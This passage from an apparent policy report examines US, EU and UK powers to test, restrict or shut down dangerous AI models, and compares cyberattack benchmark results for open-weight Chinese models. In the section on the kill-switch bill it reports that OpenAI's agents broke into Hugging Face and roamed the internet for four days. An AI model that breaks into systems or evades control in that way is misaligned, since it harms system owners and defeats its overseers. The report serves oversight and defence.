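| Emergency economic powers (President and Treasury) | A declared emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | Hours to days | Transactions in which foreigners have an interest | Whether a model's answers are protected "informational materials" |
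| Defense Production Act (President) | A need to support national defence | Days to weeks | Companies in the United States | Whether the powers are still in force, and whether they can stop sales |
| Procurement exclusion (President and Pentagon) | A finding that a supplier is a security risk | Days | The government and its contractors | Whether officials are punishing a company for its views |
| Consumer-protection law (Federal Trade Commission) | Unfair or deceptive business conduct | Weeks for a court order, often years for a full case | The company's business with US consumers | Whether offering a dangerous capability is unfair or deceptive |

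The emergency economic powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions. In some ways they fit AI services better than export controls do. The Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the Treasury would not have to argue that a chatbot's reply is an export. But Congress barred the President from using the Act to restrict informational materials such as books and films, and a court might treat a model's answers the same way. The President would also have to identify a foreign threat, which would be difficult if the main worry was American criminals.

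Under the Defense Production Act, the President can require companies to put defence orders first, and can allocate materials and services. These powers are better suited to making a developer provide something, such as computing time for the NSA's tests, than to making it stop selling a product. The Act lets the President control sales in the civilian market only for materials that are scarce and critical. An AI model is hard to describe as scarce, because millions of people can use it at once.

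Most of the Act's powers are also temporary. In 2018, Congress renewed them until 30 September 2025, and any use after that depends on a later extension. Officials should check the current expiry date with their lawyers before mentioning the Act to a developer, because a company that knows the powers have lapsed will not take the threat seriously.

Procurement exclusions can be fast, but they do little to protect the public. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use. Kahn reports that the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in early March, which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court and kept selling to other customers. An exclusion can also weaken the government's own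 defences, because its security teams may lose a tool that attackers still have.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company misleads consumers or treats them unfairly. If a developer advertised safeguards that it knew did not work, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case. If the developer was honest about a dangerous model, the FTC would have to show that the model was likely to cause consumers substantial injury, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the model's benefits did not outweigh it. A risk to power stations or military networks does not fit that test well. The FTC can ask a court for a quick temporary order, but it needs evidence that will persuade a judge.

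None of these powers is well suited to preventing Americans from misusing a model. The June directive protected against domestic misuse only incidentally. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to review which of their users are foreign nationals. A developer that learns to check nationality reliably could comply fully with a future directive of this kind while leaving its model available to American criminals. An order could do even less to prevent misuse of a model whose weights have already been published.

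### Bills before Congress

Several bills in Congress would give the government clearer powers. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

- The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to items that already fall under export rules. Mayer Brown takes its existence as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The Act would settle much of the argument about the June directive, but it would still concern foreign users only.
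- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing their most advanced models. A developer that released one without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.
- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would also require evaluation before release, as the Congressional Research Service notes. It is mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it would not tell officials whether a model can attack networks.
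- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a discussion draft that outlines security testing for advanced models.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let CISA order leading developers to build in a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The agents roamed the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office. An opinion article in CyberScoop counters that the problem will not be so simple to fix.

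Anthropic has shown that a developer can shut off its customers' access within hours. Stopping an agent that has reached other people's computers may be much harder, so a tested shutdown system would be useful. But the bill would help less with a report of dangerous capabilities, because the main difficulty for officials then is deciding whether the evidence justifies a shutdown.

Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Informal power is quick, and in the South Korean case officials used it to get what they wanted without issuing an order. But it leaves no formal decision for a court or Congress to review, and other developers cannot learn from it what the government expects.

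Congress could let a named official restrict a model immediately for 14 days if there was a credible risk of serious harm. To extend the restriction, the official would have to show test results to a judge or an independent panel with security clearances. In the June case, Commerce would have had to do this by 26 June, the day it first relaxed the controls. The law should cover both American and foreign users and apply the same standard to every developer.

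### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has step-by-step powers that US officials lack. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office does most of the enforcement.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it means for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-panel alert | Independent scientists suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it meets the Act's test for systemic risk | Nothing immediately, but the Commission can begin to investigate |
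| Information request | The Commission needs documents to check whether the developer is obeying the Act | It must supply them, including relevant test results |
| Compulsory evaluation | The documents are not enough, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk | It must give access to the model, if necessary including source code |
| Restriction | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | It must limit, withdraw or recall the model |
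| Fine | The developer broke the rules intentionally or through negligence, or did not comply with a request | It pays up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Before restricting a model, the Commission can ask its developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office can first hold talks with the company, and if the company offers promises, the Commission can make them legally binding. In the American case, the Commerce Department's main way to enforce Anthropic's promises was to threaten new controls.

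If Amazon had sent a similar report to the EU's AI Office after August, the office could have asked Anthropic for its records and set a deadline. It could then have tested Fable 5 itself or appointed independent experts to do so. The Commission would have had to give its reasons, and Anthropic could have challenged a binding decision in the EU's courts. This process would probably have produced better evidence than the June directive did, but it could easily have taken weeks or months. Until it finished, Europe would have depended on Anthropic to block the technique voluntarily.

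The Act applies to companies outside Europe if they offer a model in the EU. It gives the Commission much less control over a model that a developer uses only internally or sells only in the United States. The Commission cannot order a company to supply a model, so it could not have used these powers to restore European customers' access in June.

By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced any compulsory evaluation, restriction or fine against a developer of a general-purpose model under these powers. It may have sent information requests privately. Nobody yet knows how quickly the AI Office can act in an emergency, so the office should rehearse an emergency response with a developer and agree in advance how testers would get access.

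### What British ministers can order

British ministers have no specific power to make a developer submit a model for testing, delay a release or withdraw a model. The powers they do have cover only parts of the problem:

- Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers can restrict the transfer of controlled software and technology from Britain. This would do little about an American model on American servers.
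- Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can block or set conditions on a deal that gives someone control of a sensitive company or asset. They could use it if a foreign buyer tried to take over a British AI developer, but ordinary use of a chatbot is not such a deal.
- Under the Procurement Act 2023, they can exclude a supplier from public contracts on national security grounds. The supplier could still sell to everyone else.
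- Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage and existing law is too weak or too slow. The regulations lapse after 30 days, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers the broadest of these powers and comes closest to letting them halt access to a model quickly. They would have to show that an emergency was happening or about to happen, which would be difficult if their only evidence was a laboratory test of an unreleased model. They could forbid companies in Britain from offering access to the model, but would have trouble enforcing an order against a developer with no staff or servers there.

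UK ministers therefore depend heavily on American decisions, both to restrict a dangerous model and to keep access to a useful one. They could reduce that dependence by asking the US government for a standing exemption for UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, so that British officials who need to test a model would not lose access under a future directive.

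## Models from abroad and models with public weights

Negotiated safeguards and orders to suspend access work only if the government can reach the developer and the developer still controls the model. Many capability reports concern models that don't meet at least one of these conditions. Officials' options depend on which condition is missing.

| Kind of model | Testing | Safeguards | Withdrawal |
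|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign hosted service | Testers can open an account, but the developer sees their requests and can change the model or close the account | The developer's filters apply, and testers need its consent to switch them off | Only the developer or its own government can end the service. Other governments can try to block it |
| Foreign open-weight model | Testers can run it on their own computers without permission | Anyone with the weights can remove them | Nobody can recall it |
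| Domestic open-weight model | Testers need the developer's consent before publication and nobody's afterwards | Anyone with the weights can remove them | Officials can ask the developer to wait, but nobody can recall it after publication |

Testers should not send classified tasks to a foreign developer's hosted service, because the developer's government might learn what worries American officials. Open weights remove that problem, but testing still takes time. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July, when the model had already been publicly available for three weeks.

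### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's cyber capabilities on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

The testers used two main tasks. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The other task, UK AISI's The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The testers allowed ten attempts at it, with up to 100 million tokens for each.

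| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws through which the model could run its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Most of these figures come from NIST. The 76% figure comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, which notes that the US models are unnamed. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 failed to run its own code.

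Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven. NIST plots 95% intervals for the ExploitBench scores. For the counted results, the exact method described earlier gives 95% intervals of 0% to 9% for Kimi K3's 0 of 41 at running its own code, and 0.3% to 45% for its 1 of 10 at the network attack. The evidence that Kimi K3 was behind is therefore stronger for running its own code than for completing network attacks.

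UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly less capable than the best models but more capable than GLM-5.2. They also concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

NIST lists several limits. The results were preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests the two institutes could run. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models. The network had no active defenders and contained a route its designers had put there on purpose.

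The testers also switched off the US models' safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the test therefore did not compare Kimi K3 with the models customers normally get. An attacker who can't get past an American developer's filters may find Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses. Officials who read only that the Chinese model was "well behind" could easily miss this.

### The gap as a deadline

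In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

UK AISI compared each open model's release date with those of closed models that performed about as well. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On The Last Ones, a test network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old, so "four to seven months" slightly understates its lag. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer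 networks than short tasks.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The gap gives defenders a rough deadline:

date when attackers may have the capability = release date of the closed model + gap

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, so defenders could expect an open-weight equivalent between August and November. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at the end of August. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 developed working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But GLM-5.3 completed only three of the 13 long attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it, while GPT-6 Astra completed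 nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. The August estimate was about right for writing exploits but too early for long attacks.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so by the same calculation an open-weight model of similar ability would be released between January and April 2027. Astra broke into UK AISI's hardest practice network in every completed attempt. Organisations with similar networks should plan for January, because being late would be much worse than being ready a few months early.

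The estimated date could still change. UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. New US limits on renting advanced chips abroad might delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The gap also depends on the task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a security company's test in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications, more per run than any of the five closed models, so attackers doing that kind of work may not need to wait for open models to catch up.

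Officials should not apply the four-to-seven-month figure to biology, because UK AISI tested only cyber capabilities and says that readers cannot draw conclusions about others. The gap varies with what is measured. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber but about six months behind overall. The gap in biology could differ too, because a developer might train heavily on code and very little on laboratory work, or the reverse.

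Biology also lacks a good measure of when one model has matched another, because exam scores are a poor guide to how much a model helps in the laboratory. Even an accurate estimate of the time between them would be less useful as a deadline than in cybersecurity, because several months may be enough to repair software but not to develop a vaccine. Some biological design models had public weights from the start, so defenders never had a period of controlled access in which to prepare.

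### What officials can still do

**Public warnings.** CAISI can publish a model's results as soon as they are reliable, and CISA can issue practical warnings that tell organisations what to fix. Woodward and Rogoyski note that attackers using AI have so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Small companies can fix these without knowing about Kimi K3.

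When a capable open-weight model appears, CISA can shorten the patching deadlines it already sets for federal agencies. It should begin with the kinds of software the model attacked successfully.

**Bans on official use.** *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that had not become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. A section of the Senate's defence bill would ban models from ten named Chinese developers, and models substantially derived from them, at the Pentagon. Such bans can keep government data away from foreign servers and reduce the risk of hidden flaws, but they don't stop attackers from using the same models. The FIREWALL Act has exceptions for national security and security research, and CAISI would need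 these exceptions to keep testing the models.

**Limits on hosting.** Few people can run the largest open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter. Most users will therefore rent it from a cloud company, which can check identities, watch for attacks and close accounts. Limits on hosting would work much less well for GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters and would fit on a single powerful machine. Attackers could also rent either model from a host in another country.

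**Talks before publication** are the best option for an American open-weight model, because only they can prevent the release. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly leaves out such models, so CAISI would have to start the talks. It should test the model after further training has removed its refusals, since users will remove them too. It could then ask the developer to give the model to security companies first, or to publish a less capable version.

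Z.ai did something similar without an American order. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and vetted security partners took part in the testing. Two weeks was probably too short, since testing and repairs took 35 days in the earlier example. Users could also remove any safeguards that Z.ai added.

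American officials can ask a foreign developer or its government to delay a release. CAISI could at least have sent Moonshot its results before 27 July and explained what worried the testers. Moonshot might have ignored a request to delay, but making one would have taken almost no effort.

The administration has also considered stronger measures. After Kimi K3 appeared, officials discussed procurement limits and security warnings, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios. In 2025 the Commerce Department had examined putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Listing them might stop American companies from dealing with them, but it would not delete copies of their models that people had already downloaded.

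### Whether to restrict open weights

The main argument for restricting publication of a model's weights is that publication is permanent. UK AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Another argument is that the damage from a dangerous model falls on people other than the company that published it.

The main argument against restrictions is that defenders use these models too. They can run one without sending sensitive data to a developer, and nobody can suddenly take it away. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the attack by OpenAI's agents. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in real organisations' networks. Open-weight models can also serve as the reserve that Woodward and Rogoyski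 recommend to allied governments.

An American restriction would not bind Chinese developers either. It could leave American defenders dependent on Chinese models while attackers used any model they liked. American alternatives are only starting to appear. Reflection AI, a US start-up, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026.

Officials can compare each new model with the best weights already public instead of setting a general rule. If an American model is no better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.3, delaying it would achieve very little. If it is as capable as GPT-6 Astra, publishing its weights could deprive every defender of several months of preparation, so the government should try hard to delay it. The government has even more reason to delay a model with a biological capability that no public model has, because the harm could be much greater.

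### The US–China incident channel

According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 and left chip export controls out of the discussion. Five days later, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two governments set up a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American statement uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

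The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents it would cover or what each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a way to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one told the other (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). The United States doesn't yet have a general requirement for companies to report such incidents.

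On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails", but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and its report is weak evidence without an official text. Trump told the wider summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

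By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working or that the two had exchanged testing methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even a working channel might not help with a capability report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A warning that Moonshot is about to publish a dangerous model would not be such an incident. American officials should ask for the channel to also cover planned releases, though they should then expect Chinese questions about American models.

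### What allied testers can share

Open-weight models are the easiest for allies to test together, because no developer has to agree. Each country can run the same version on its own computers and compare results. UK AISI and CAISI worked together on Kimi K3 a month after the June directive cut UK AISI off from Anthropic's models. They could combine a public benchmark with UK AISI's own practice network. More countries compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July, according to UK AISI.

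Work on unreleased American models is harder to share. CAISI may have promised the developer confidentiality, and NSA's benchmark and threshold are classified. Classified material can still be shared with allies, and American and British intelligence agencies regularly exchange secrets, but NSA has to approve the release and the recipients need clearances. A British official at GCHQ might therefore learn a model's classified score while a tester at UK AISI could not. Members of the network without close intelligence ties to Washington would probably learn nothing.

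If NSA gives a model a low score and UK AISI gives it a high one, the two teams need to compare tasks, token budgets and failed attempts to find out why, but classification may prevent that. NSA could write a short unclassified summary for each model it tests, with the type of attack, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts and a recommended precaution. Allied testers could then repeat the unclassified parts of the tests and warn their own network operators without seeing the secret tasks.
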